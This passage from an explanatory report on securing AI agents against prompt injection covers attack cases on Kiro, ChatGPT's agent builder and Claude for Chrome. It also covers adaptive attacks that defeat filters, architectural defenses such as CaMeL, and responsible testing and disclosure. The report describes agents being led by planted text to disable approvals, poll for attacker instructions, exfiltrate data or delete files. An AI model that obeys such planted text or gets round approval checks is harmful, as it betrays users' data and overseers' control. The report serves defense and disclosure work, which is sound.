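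The idea wasn't new either. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes tests from Kiro's release day in 2025 in which planted text could make the agent add a malicious MCP server through a settings file of the same name. Protecting one file at a time evidently left others open. Barring the agent from writing to any file that can start a program would be more reliable, though AWS would have to keep track of which files those are.

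An attacker could switch off approvals in ChatGPT's builder for Workspace Agents. Users describe the agent they want in ordinary language, and the builder sets it up with access to services such as Outlook or Slack. Zenity Labs found that a link to the builder could contain this description, which the builder carried out as soon as the page loaded. The victim had to click the link while logged in with access to the builder, and had to have already connected at least one service.

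The attacker's description could make the builder attach the victim's connected services to a new agent, change Outlook's approval setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask", and publish the agent. It could also schedule the agent to check the mailbox every five minutes for further instructions from the attacker. Even previewing the agent ran it on the victim's real accounts. No consent screen appeared, because the victim had already given consent when first connecting the services for their own use of ChatGPT, and that consent also covered the agent the attacker had designed.

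OpenAI fixed the problem four days after Zenity Labs reported it on 4 June 2026. Zenity Labs gives two causes: the builder carried out text from a link without asking, and written instructions could change the approval settings. Fixing only the first would stop the attack by link, but an attacker who got text into the builder another way could still try the same thing. Only a control that the user operates directly should be able to turn approvals off.

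A click doesn't prove that the user approved an action. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, waits for the user to click before running one of nine built-in tasks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at Manifold Security could forge this click from another extension because Claude for Chrome didn't check whether it was real. If the user had chosen to let Claude act without asking, the agent could then read the user's mail without any visible sign.

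### What an approval should cover

The usual remedy is to bind each approval to one exact action. Suppose the mail assistant shows its user a message to Dana, and the user presses "send". The harness could store a record like this:

```json
{ "tool": "send_email",
  "tool_definition_hash": "41ab...",
  "arguments_hash": "9f2c...",
  "uses": 1,
  "expires": "10:05" }
```

Just before sending, the harness recomputes both hashes from the call it is about to run. If the recipient, any word of the message or the server's description of the tool has changed, the hashes don't match and the harness refuses to run the call. Each record is valid for only one use, so the model can't use it to send the message twice. The model must not be able to write these records, and the window has to show the user everything that the hash covers. Otherwise, the user could approve an attacker's hidden argument without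 seeing it.

In the Kiro attack, such a record would have covered one request to one address. It would have stopped the attack only if Kiro had also required a separate approval for changing the settings and waited for the answer.

Requiring more approvals risks approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. Neither the Kiro nor the Agent Builder attack depended on this, so they provide no evidence about how common it is. In July 2025, AWS responded to several reports about Amazon Q Developer by requiring confirmation for more commands. According to a copy of its bulletin at OffSeq, these include find and grep, which programmers constantly use to search files. Each new requirement closes a real security hole, but users will see many more requests, nearly all of them for harmless searches.

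A harness could ask for approval less often by asking only when a server's installed packages have changed. At Corelight, an assistant started one server 162 times in a week, and each start would have needed approval if the harness asked every time. But the launcher's cache held only 19 builds of that server, all of the same release, or about one every two days. Asking only when the packages changed would have meant three or four requests a week. If the packages had been frozen, there would have been no requests until someone chose to update them, which is when a person has a reason to check them.

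## Designs that remove a weakness, and what they cost

Suppose a developer learns that a stranger's email can make a mail assistant forward the user's invoices. The developer could train the model to resist such emails or filter them out, which would make the attack succeed less often. They could also assume that some of these emails will get through, and redesign the tools so that a misled model still can't send invoices to a stranger. A redesign can prevent the attack entirely, but it usually also prevents the assistant from doing some of the work that people wanted it to do.

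### Filters and training against an attacker who adapts

Developers often test a defense on a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails can change the wording and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against attacks that adapt in this way. Some of the defenses use prompts that mark where text came from or repeat the user's request after the outside text. Others train the model on example attacks, screen text with a separate classifier, or rely on a check that is meant to stay secret from the attacker. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

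The researchers used three automated attack methods. In each, a program proposed a text, measured how close it came to working, and used the result to write the next one. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defense they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed, and most of the 12 defenses failed more than 90% of the time.

Two of the prompt-based defenses let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. A classifier called PIGuard did better than the other filters, but attacks still got past it 71% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search found a successful attack in 69%, while the human participants collectively found one in every scenario.

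These conditions favour the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and could see how confident a classifier was in each decision. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant and never learns the result has much less information. But *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a weaker attacker can still do well. Its attacker learned only how often each text succeeded and had six rounds of rewriting. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it let through 4.6% of the adaptive attacks, which means that much of the protection came from the model.

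Newer models resist prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it. Attempts succeeded 8,648 times and worked on every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The participants could see the whole conversation, which most real attackers can't.

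Even the lowest of these rates is a problem when attackers can easily make many attempts. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that under 1% of older human-written attacks succeed against some current models, but that resistance drops as the attacker becomes more capable. OpenAI trained a model to attack other models, and *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that it had some success against every model it trained against. Attackers still get around filters and training, though it takes more effort than before.

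Better training also can't help a filter that reads only the text when the words don't show whether the agent should comply, as with the earlier request for salaries. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a file. Such a filter has to treat it the same way whether the user or a stranger wrote it.

The AutoDojo results fit this argument. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left open. A request to change an address to one the user has typed leaves nothing open. A request to "do everything on the to-do list at this web address" lets whoever wrote the list choose the actions, so a planted item only has to look like another item on the list. With no defense, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user had specified everything and in 87.5% when the user had left the action open.

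### Why keep the filter?

Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers a useful but limited layer. Classifiers are easy to add because the agent's model doesn't have to change, and they stop some unsophisticated attacks. They also make other attacks harder, because an attacker has to get past the filter as well as find an open path.

Filters and more resistant models can also reduce the risk of harm that permissions don't prevent. For example, a sentence planted in the text an assistant is summarizing could make it wrongly report that a meeting is cancelled. Rules about tool calls don't block this, because the assistant is supposed to write summaries.

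However, filters can also remove harmless text that an agent needs. In the AutoDojo tests, PIGuard and another classifier, ProtectAI, cut the completion of ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model for this reason. A developer should measure this loss before adding a filter, and shouldn't give an agent wider permissions because a filter is in place.

### Six patterns that limit a misled model

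In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the assumption that an attacker can mislead the model. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that an agent able to do anything can meet this standard with current models, so each of their six patterns gives up some generality:

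1. Action selector: the model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service assistant might only be able to fetch a link to the last order or open the password settings.
2. Plan-then-execute: the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data.
3. Map-reduce: a separate model examines each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. The agent then combines the answers.
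4. Dual LLM: a privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.
5. Code-then-execute: the privileged model writes a complete program, which can call tools and quarantined models.
6. Context minimization: the harness removes text that the model no longer needs. For example, it can delete a customer's message after turning it into a database query, so that the message can't talk the model into offering a discount.

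The paper's schedule assistant uses plan-then-execute. A user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to reading today's entries and sending one email to John's address. The harness then permits only those two calls, so instructions that a stranger planted in a calendar invitation can't add a third call or change the recipient.

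The invitation can still change what the email says, so John might receive a false schedule. Fixing the plan also doesn't prevent misuse of the tools in it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant whose fixed plan is to search for files and move them. Planted text could lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, using only those two commands.

Their invoice assistant uses map-reduce to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounting department. If one model read the whole folder, instructions in a malicious file could make it collect other documents and send them to an attacker. Instead, the harness runs a separate model on each file and accepts only a yes or no answer to whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can change only its own answer, so at worst it is emailed to accounting, which an attacker could achieve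 anyway by submitting a fake invoice.

This protection depends on the last step, in which a model writes the email to accounting. If that model reads the selected files, or even their names, the planted text again reaches a model that can send mail. It would be safer to have ordinary code attach the files. The design also needs 40 model runs instead of one, and a model that sees only one file can't detect that two invoices are duplicates.

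### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025. It combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns and adds labels that follow each piece of data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), who extend the system in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
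2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables that the privileged model doesn't see.
3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities".
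5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the argument values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

The request from the start of this report, "Did anyone move a meeting today? If so, let Dana know", might produce this simplified plan if the user has supplied Dana's address:

```python
emails = read_email(folder="inbox", since="today")
change = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Has a meeting moved? Summarise the change.", emails)
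if change.moved:
    send_email(to="dana@example.com", body=change.summary)
```

Suppose the inbox contains the stranger's email asking for the latest invoices. The plan was complete before the interpreter opened any mail, and none of its steps looks for invoices. The stranger's text reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call a tool. The text can still affect the two values this model returns, so it could make the assistant send Dana a message when no meeting had moved, and could determine what the message says.

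In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the property that survives "control-flow integrity", meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs but can't add one.

The labels deal with attacks on the values. A strict policy for the sending tool could require two things:

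allow send_email(to, body) only if trusted(to) and to ∈ readers(body).

The policy requires that the recipient's address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read the message. Dana's address came from the user, so it meets the first condition. If the user had asked the assistant to find the address in the day's mail, a stranger could have planted a false one. The plan would be the same, but the address would be labeled as coming from an email, and the policy would block the call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient like this as its example of what CaMeL's labels add to a fixed plan.

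The second condition may block a legitimate request. The summary comes from the day's emails, and Dana may not have received them. If the policy allows only an email's sender and recipients to read its contents, it will block the message the user asked for. The developer could loosen the rule or have the assistant ask the user, but either choice gives up some protection or convenience.

### What happens on AgentDojo

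Researchers have tested CaMeL mostly on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, Slack, banking and travel booking. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, such as sending a payment to the wrong account. Each test places an attack in a tool's output, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in its area gives 949 combinations, though some studies use fewer.

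Several groups have rerun CaMeL since its publication. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) report that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL's released code, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. In the paper's main tests, which used GPT-4o-mini, an agent with no defense completed 68 tasks, and 198 of the 629 attacks succeeded against it. Ma and Schmid built a competing system and wrote the software that connected CaMeL to their tests, so another team might get better results from CaMeL.

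Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its full set of policies and Claude Haiku 4.5, again without any attacks. It completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 cases the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a better model might fix. In another 17, both CaMeL and the researchers' extension of it refused the plan on security grounds. A better model wouldn't necessarily help there, because the policies forbid some things that users legitimately ask for.

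Peters-Gill and colleagues used newer models and switched the policies off to test the fixed plan alone. They divided each AgentDojo area among several cooperating agents. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With CaMeL in each agent, the rates were 0.5% and 0.4%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL makes that model safer. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 may not resist stronger attacks written for it.

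AgentDojo's fixed attacks are therefore becoming too easy for the best models. The AutoDojo tests are more informative because their attacker adapts. In those tests, CaMeL was the most effective of ten defenses overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defense. CaMeL's design is a better argument for it, because rewording an email can't add a step to a plan the privileged model has already written.

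CaMeL seems to reduce the completion of ordinary tasks less when the model is better. On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

### Three designs that followed

CaMeL was built for one agent, and its protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a system in which every agent ran CaMeL. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent then included the summary in its written request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction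 and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

This is another case where parts that are safe individually become unsafe when chained together. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two channels. One carries the written instruction, which may not contain anything that came from a tool. The other carries everything else as labelled variables that the receiving agent's privileged model can't see. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but its completion rate on the professional tasks was 3.2 points lower than ordinary CaMeL's.

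CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. CaMeL checks one call at a time, so it may carry out nine steps of a plan and then block the tenth. It also has no natural way to express rules about order, such as requiring an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the company network. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a diagram of every path it could take, and a program called a model checker searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the problem and tries to repair the plan.

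In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL can't express. CaMeLoT can't replace CaMeL, because it could fully reproduce only 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. Most of the other six depend on facts that are available only when the plan runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file.

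SecureClaw lets the agent work step by step instead of committing to a plan in advance, but keeps sensitive data away from the model. When a tool returns an invoice, a separate program stores it and gives the model a reference number and a short summary. To send the invoice, the model proposes a complete request, including the recipient. A policy program approves the request, and another program checks that the request exactly matches the approval before sending the invoice, as with the approval record in the previous section.

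On AgentDojo, SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL in the same paper. Of 629 attacks, 4 succeeded, all using actions the policy permitted. In three, the agent dealt with the wrong person or account, or the policy lacked context it needed. In the fourth, a permitted action affected the wrong item. A more detailed policy might have stopped these attacks, but someone would have had to anticipate the need for it.

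### Where the costs fall

The tasks most at risk are those where the agent must read something before it knows what to do. An agent with a fixed plan can't carry out a to-do list it hasn't seen. If it makes a new plan after reading the list, whoever wrote the list chooses its actions. That may be fine if only the user can edit the list, but no design can both follow the instructions on a public web page and ignore them. The user has to specify which actions the agent may take in response to the page.

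The amount of extra computation depends heavily on the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added tokens (the units of text that a model processes) equal to 1.88 times the unprotected agent's total. A version built on another system, Fides, added 29.6 times that total because it called the planning model again with the full history at every step. The extra tokens matter less for an agent that pays a few large bills than for one that answers thousands of routine questions.

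Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. For AgentDojo's simulated tools, CaMeL needed 28 policies for functions that change something and rules for labelling the output of 46 others. Each tool's documentation also had to describe the exact format of its results, because the privileged model writes code to process those results without seeing them. A company with hundreds of real tools would have far more to write, and every new MCP server would add more.

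Even with good policies, some attacks stay within what the system allows. In the tests on computer-use agents, misleading items on the screen could still influence which of its planned steps the agent took. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three other gaps. CaMeL trusts the user's initial request, so it doesn't protect a user who pastes in a malicious prompt. An attacker may manipulate the answer the user reads. Information can also leak through side channels, such as how long a step takes or, as in ZombieAgent, which pages the agent opens.

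Some evidence also suggests that structural controls don't help every kind of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified gate based on CaMeL's principle and another permission system, Progent, on agents that work by running shell commands. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut task completion by 64–75% on three of four models. Only a specially trained model, Meta SecAlign, gave a measurable improvement. The paper limits these conclusions to its own adaptations, which left out most of CaMeL. Still, a shell command can do almost anything, so a gate has much less information to base a decision on than a policy for a tool that only sends mail. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack also defeated Meta SecAlign, so it isn't a safe substitute.

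It is practical for developers to narrow the tools first, because there is less for later controls to block if the agent can't run arbitrary commands. A full system like CaMeL makes most sense for an agent that must combine private data, outside text and consequential actions, and whose tasks are predictable enough to plan. For simpler agents, developers can often get the same protection by removing a permission.

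The table lists repairs for the weaknesses described so far. Structural repairs, if set up correctly, still work when the model follows an attacker's instructions. Partial repairs make harm less likely or limit it.

| Weakness | Structural repair | Partial repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tools or accounts with more access than the task needs | Remove the tool, or use a narrow token that expires | Tell the model to prefer the narrower tool |
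| One service account for all users | Connect to each system with the signed-in user's own permissions | Have the agent's model judge who may see what |
| Harmful values in a permitted call | Check each value against a policy the model can't change, as ScopeGate does | Check only the format of the values |
| Planted text that changes the agent's actions | Fix the plan before reading the text, and let only a model without tools read it | Train the model, filter the text or mark where it came from |
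| Tools that are safe alone but harmful together | Withhold one of the properties in the Rule of Two, or check data labels before every call | Ask the user to approve risky combinations |
| Open paths out of the system | Remove the paths the task doesn't need, and permit only specific pages and actions on the rest | Allow whole domains, or scan outgoing requests for private data |
| Tools that can fetch internal addresses | Put the tool on a network with no route to internal systems | Check the text of the address |
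| Tool descriptions or packages that change after approval | Compare a hash of the description at each use, and run packages installed from a lock file with hashes | Name a version of the main package only |
| Untrusted text in memories or settings | Keep source labels on memories, and stop the agent from writing files that can start programs | Show the user each memory before saving it |
| Approvals that cover more than the user saw | Bind each approval to one exact call and one use | Ask for confirmation more often |

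## Testing a weakness and reporting it to those who can fix it

Suppose someone outside the company that develops a mail assistant suspects that an attack could make it forward its user's invoices to a stranger. The fix is probably a change to the harness, which only the developer can make. A screenshot of one odd email is unlikely to persuade a busy security team to redesign the tool that sends email. The person reporting the weakness has to show that the attack works, how often it works and which check is missing, without accessing anyone else's mail.

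### Setting up a harmless test

The finder opens two mail accounts, one for the user and one for the stranger, and connects the user's account to the assistant with the settings an ordinary customer would have. The user's mailbox contains a few invented invoices, each with a made-up reference such as `TEST-INV-7Q4K`. The finder sends an email with planted text from the stranger's account, then asks the assistant a normal question about the day's mail. If an invoice turns up in the stranger's account, the attack has worked.

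The made-up references keep real data out of the test and make the result easier to believe. A model can invent a convincing invoice, so plausible figures don't prove that the assistant opened the file. Output containing `TEST-INV-7Q4K` is better evidence, because the model is very unlikely to guess that string. The same method works for passwords and access tokens. The finder plants a dummy credential that grants no access, then searches for it in outgoing requests, logs and public pages.

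To test a coding agent, the finder can copy the workflow into their own repository and replace its secrets with dummies. Meged attacked the vendors' repositories, so there was no doubt that the settings were real, but a live repository can hold working tokens. A finder who tests a copy has to show that its settings match the original's.

Some attacks can affect accounts or files outside the test. Greshake and colleagues' mail attack could spread from one assistant to another, so anyone repeating it needs an address book containing only test accounts. One of the MCP servers in the ToFu study deleted files outside its workspace, which is a good reason to test on a disposable machine.

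Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes good-faith rules that researchers want to borrow from cybersecurity: do no harm to users, safeguard privacy and report responsibly. In practice, this means stopping once the test has shown the weakness. If a dummy invoice has arrived, for example, the finder doesn't need to check whether the assistant can also reach a colleague's files. Repeating the same test on the same accounts is fine, because it gives the finder no new access. If somebody else's data appears, the finder should stop, keep no copy and tell the developer what happened.

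### What safe harbour covers

Even a harmless test can break a product's terms of service. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI has warned that leading AI companies' terms prohibit outside safety research and so expose researchers to account bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, defines a safe harbour as an organisation's statement that it authorises good-faith research and won't take legal action over it. Good-faith research means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw.

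In a July 2024 copy of its bug bounty policy, OpenAI promised safe harbour for research that followed its guidelines. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard safe harbour for AI testing that organisations can adopt instead of writing their own.

A safe harbour binds only the organisation that offers it and covers only the systems its programme lists. This is a bigger problem with agents than with most software. The invoice test, for example, may involve the assistant's developer, a mail provider and a third company that runs the mail tool's server. If only the developer offers a safe harbour, the other two can still object to what happens on their systems. The finder can check all three policies or replace the outside services with local copies.

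A company's promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy against charging good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI systems. Other countries have their own laws. A company's promise also doesn't stop an automated abuse filter from suspending the finder's account during a test, so Longpre, Appel and their co-authors have asked companies for both technical and legal protection.

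### How often does the attack work?

A language model's output usually involves some randomness, so the same email may succeed in one run and fail in the next. One success shows that the attack is possible, but a single failure is only weak evidence that the assistant can resist it. Before testing, the finder should decide on the wording of the email, the user's question and what counts as success. They can run the test, say, 40 times, each in a new session with the assistant's memory cleared, and report the result of every run.

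Suppose 14 of the 40 runs succeed. The observed rate p is 14/40, or 35%, but another 40 runs would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 14 successes in 40 runs, the interval goes from about 22% to 50%. If many finders repeated the experiment and each calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

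A 35% success rate means the attack usually fails, but a stranger can send more than one email. If five tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. At the two ends of the interval, it would be about 71% and 97%. The tries may not be independent, though. A filter that catches an email once will probably catch an identical copy, and five copies in one inbox may reach the model together.

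The number of runs matters even when every run succeeds. Radware reported that all its tests of ShadowLeak succeeded but did not say how many it ran. The lower bound of the Wilson interval for the success rate would be 57% with 5 runs and 96% with 100.

A finder who tries 20 wordings a few times each and reports only the best one will probably overstate its success rate, because that wording may just have been lucky. It is better to choose a wording and then run it another 40 times, and to report how many of the other wordings failed. The finder should also do 40 runs with an ordinary email in place of the planted one. If the agent sends out no invoices in those runs, the planted text probably caused the leak.

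It also helps to count what happened at each stage:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| The assistant read the planted email | 40 of 40 runs |
| The model proposed sending an invoice to the stranger | 14 of 40 runs |
| The harness carried out the call | 14 of 14 calls |
| The invoice arrived | 14 of 14 messages |

The harness carried out every call the model proposed, which points to the architectural weakness.

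If the developer releases a fix and none of 40 new runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 7%. This upper limit comes from solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, which gives the rate at which 40 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. The Wilson formula, which allows for error in both directions, gives a limit of about 9%. At a true rate of 7%, an attacker with five independent tries would succeed about 30% of the time. Getting the limit below 1% would take about 300 runs without a success, and the result would still apply only to the tested wording of the email, which an attacker could keep rewriting.

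The stage counts make it easier to judge a fix. If the model no longer proposes the call in any of the 40 runs, the test doesn't show whether the harness would refuse it. If the model proposes it 13 times and the harness refuses all 13, the finder has seen the new check work. The developer can also skip the model and pass the bad call directly to the harness, as Mellafe Zuvic did with a fixed output. An ordinary code check returns the same result for the same call every time, so a few well-chosen calls can be better evidence of a structural repair than hundreds of emails.

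### What goes in the report

The developer should be able to repeat the test from the report alone. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave other details to a free-text box. Developers told them that they also need the version, the location and how the finder reached the model. Claude, for example, is available through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products. For an agent, the developer also needs the harness version, because two harnesses can handle the same tool call differently.

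A short report on an invented product might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Example Mail Assistant 4.2, web version, with its default model on 1 March; mail server package 1.8.0 |
| Configuration | Default settings, which don't require approval for sending; new session and empty memory for each run |
| Permissions held | One token that can read every folder and send mail as the user |
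| Path from untrusted input to effect | Stranger's email → inbox search → model's context → `send_email` call → stranger's address |
| Trust decision that failed | The harness accepted a recipient taken from a stranger's email without asking the user |
| Rate | 14 of 40 runs (35%; 95% interval 22% to 50%); 0 of 40 with an ordinary email; the harness carried out all 14 proposed calls |
| Impact | Anyone who can email the user may be able to obtain invoices; shown with dummy invoices only |
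| Suggested structural repair | Require approval for any recipient the user hasn't supplied, and show the full address and attachments |
| Proposed dates | Sent on 1 March; publication proposed for 30 May, or earlier if a fix is available |

The planted email and the logs would go in a private attachment, with the time and session identifier of each run so the developer can find the matching records.

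The trust decision is the most important entry for an architectural weakness. If the finder writes only that the assistant obeyed a malicious email, the developer may respond by filtering the email's wording. Naming the missing check makes it clearer what to build. But someone outside the company usually can't see the harness's code, and academics Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that reporters could always know what caused a flaw in a closed system. The finder should say which parts they observed and which they inferred. In this case, they saw the harness send the message without asking, and inferred that it doesn't check where the address came from.

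The suggested fix can also affect how a finder handles the report. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes between security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a security vulnerability must be reproducible and clearly undesirable, attackers must be able to use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it must have a specific, feasible technical fix. An approval step for new recipients would count as a specific fix, but "make the model more careful" hardly would. Transluce generally tells the developer about security vulnerabilities before publishing.

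Finders should also say whether they have already published the weakness or plan to do so soon. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this was critical for setting priorities, but of the forms compared, only those of Google and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) included a question about it. CERT/CC is a body at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and developers coordinate disclosure.

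### Who can repair which link

Several companies may have built parts of the invoice chain, and the finder has to decide which of them should get the report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility, and its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes what different parties can do. Developers of the underlying models can work on defenses against prompt injection and help others add safeguards. Deployers can isolate the agent, limit its permissions, monitor it and keep logs. Users decide what to use the agent for and how much access to give it.

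The Forum puts tool and harness providers in one group and defines what they supply, but doesn't assign them any duties. This is an odd omission, because elsewhere the brief calls the harness a natural point for verification and enforcement, since the agent's actions pass through it. Harness makers and tool providers also need separate entries when the finder traces the invoice attack, because they can repair different links:

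| Party | What it can repair in the invoice chain | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow planted text less often | Users of every product with that model, though some attacks will still work |
| Harness maker | Refuse recipients taken from untrusted text, or ask the user first | Everyone who uses the harness |
| Tool provider | Offer reading and sending as separate tools with separate permissions | People who install the tool and choose the narrower permission |
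| Deployer | Issue a read-only token, or block mail to outside addresses | The deployer's own users |
| User | Withdraw the permission to send, or connect a mailbox without invoices | That user |

The report should go first to the harness maker, who can stop the attack for the most people without removing the sending tool. The model developer should get a copy because its model followed the planted text in 14 runs. If the harness already had a recipient check but a company's administrator had turned it off, the administrator could fix the problem at once. The finder might still ask the harness maker why the check was so easy to turn off.

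These roles often overlap. OpenAI develops ChatGPT's model and harness and runs the service, so one report can cover all three. The finder still has to choose between two programmes, because OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty to its existing security programme in March (OpenAI, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, teams from both programmes review submissions and sort them by scope and ownership, so choosing the wrong one shouldn't matter much.

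A person who connects several MCP servers on their own computer is both deployer and user. They can remove a dangerous combination immediately, but removing it doesn't warn others who use the same one. Since each server may work as documented, they should describe the whole chain to every maintainer and ask each for a specific change, such as a separate permission for sending.

### One report for several recipients

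Someone who finds a weakness may have to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, based on forms and a proposed framework that they read in mid-2025. The forms ranged from 7 fields, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page, to 53, at MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Eight of the organisations shared or coordinated reports with others, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

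The researchers then built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source system that prepares one report for several recipients. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security researchers and incident databases. People who write reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more detail. FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the questions relevant to the case.

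FLARE-AI first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, FLARE-AI directs the person to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even sending the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, it produces a file that other software can read and suggests recipients. It has optional fields for statistics and the steps to reproduce the flaw, so a finder could include the 14 successes in 40 runs.

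FLARE-AI follows *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and others at Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions. As Stanford HAI explains, that paper proposed a standard report template with good-faith rules, legal and technical protection for researchers, and a central body to pass reports between companies. FLARE-AI implements the template and does part of the central body's work, but it can't protect anyone from a lawsuit or an account ban.

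FLARE-AI launched as a demo. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), the launch post of 1 July, said that it could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. One of its connections is to VINCE, which CERT/CC uses to coordinate vulnerability reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC experts review a report and, if it warrants this, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Neither announcement gives the number of reports filed or an example of a flaw fixed as a result. Security researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had already found, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster handling.

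FLARE-AI may also be less helpful for a flaw in a chain of tools than for a flaw in one model. When a finder names an affected model, FLARE-AI can add that model's developer to the recipients, but the finder may still have to track down the maintainer of a small MCP server. Support for flaws that spread through software dependencies is also future work.

Details of an unfixed weakness are more likely to leak when more organisations receive them. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, and it is designed to send the full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases. It preselects recipients, so the finder should check the list before sending the report. Until more organisations are connected to FLARE-AI, the finder will mostly have to contact each company directly. They can still use FLARE-AI to prepare the report and its directory of 15 reporting systems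 to find where to send it.

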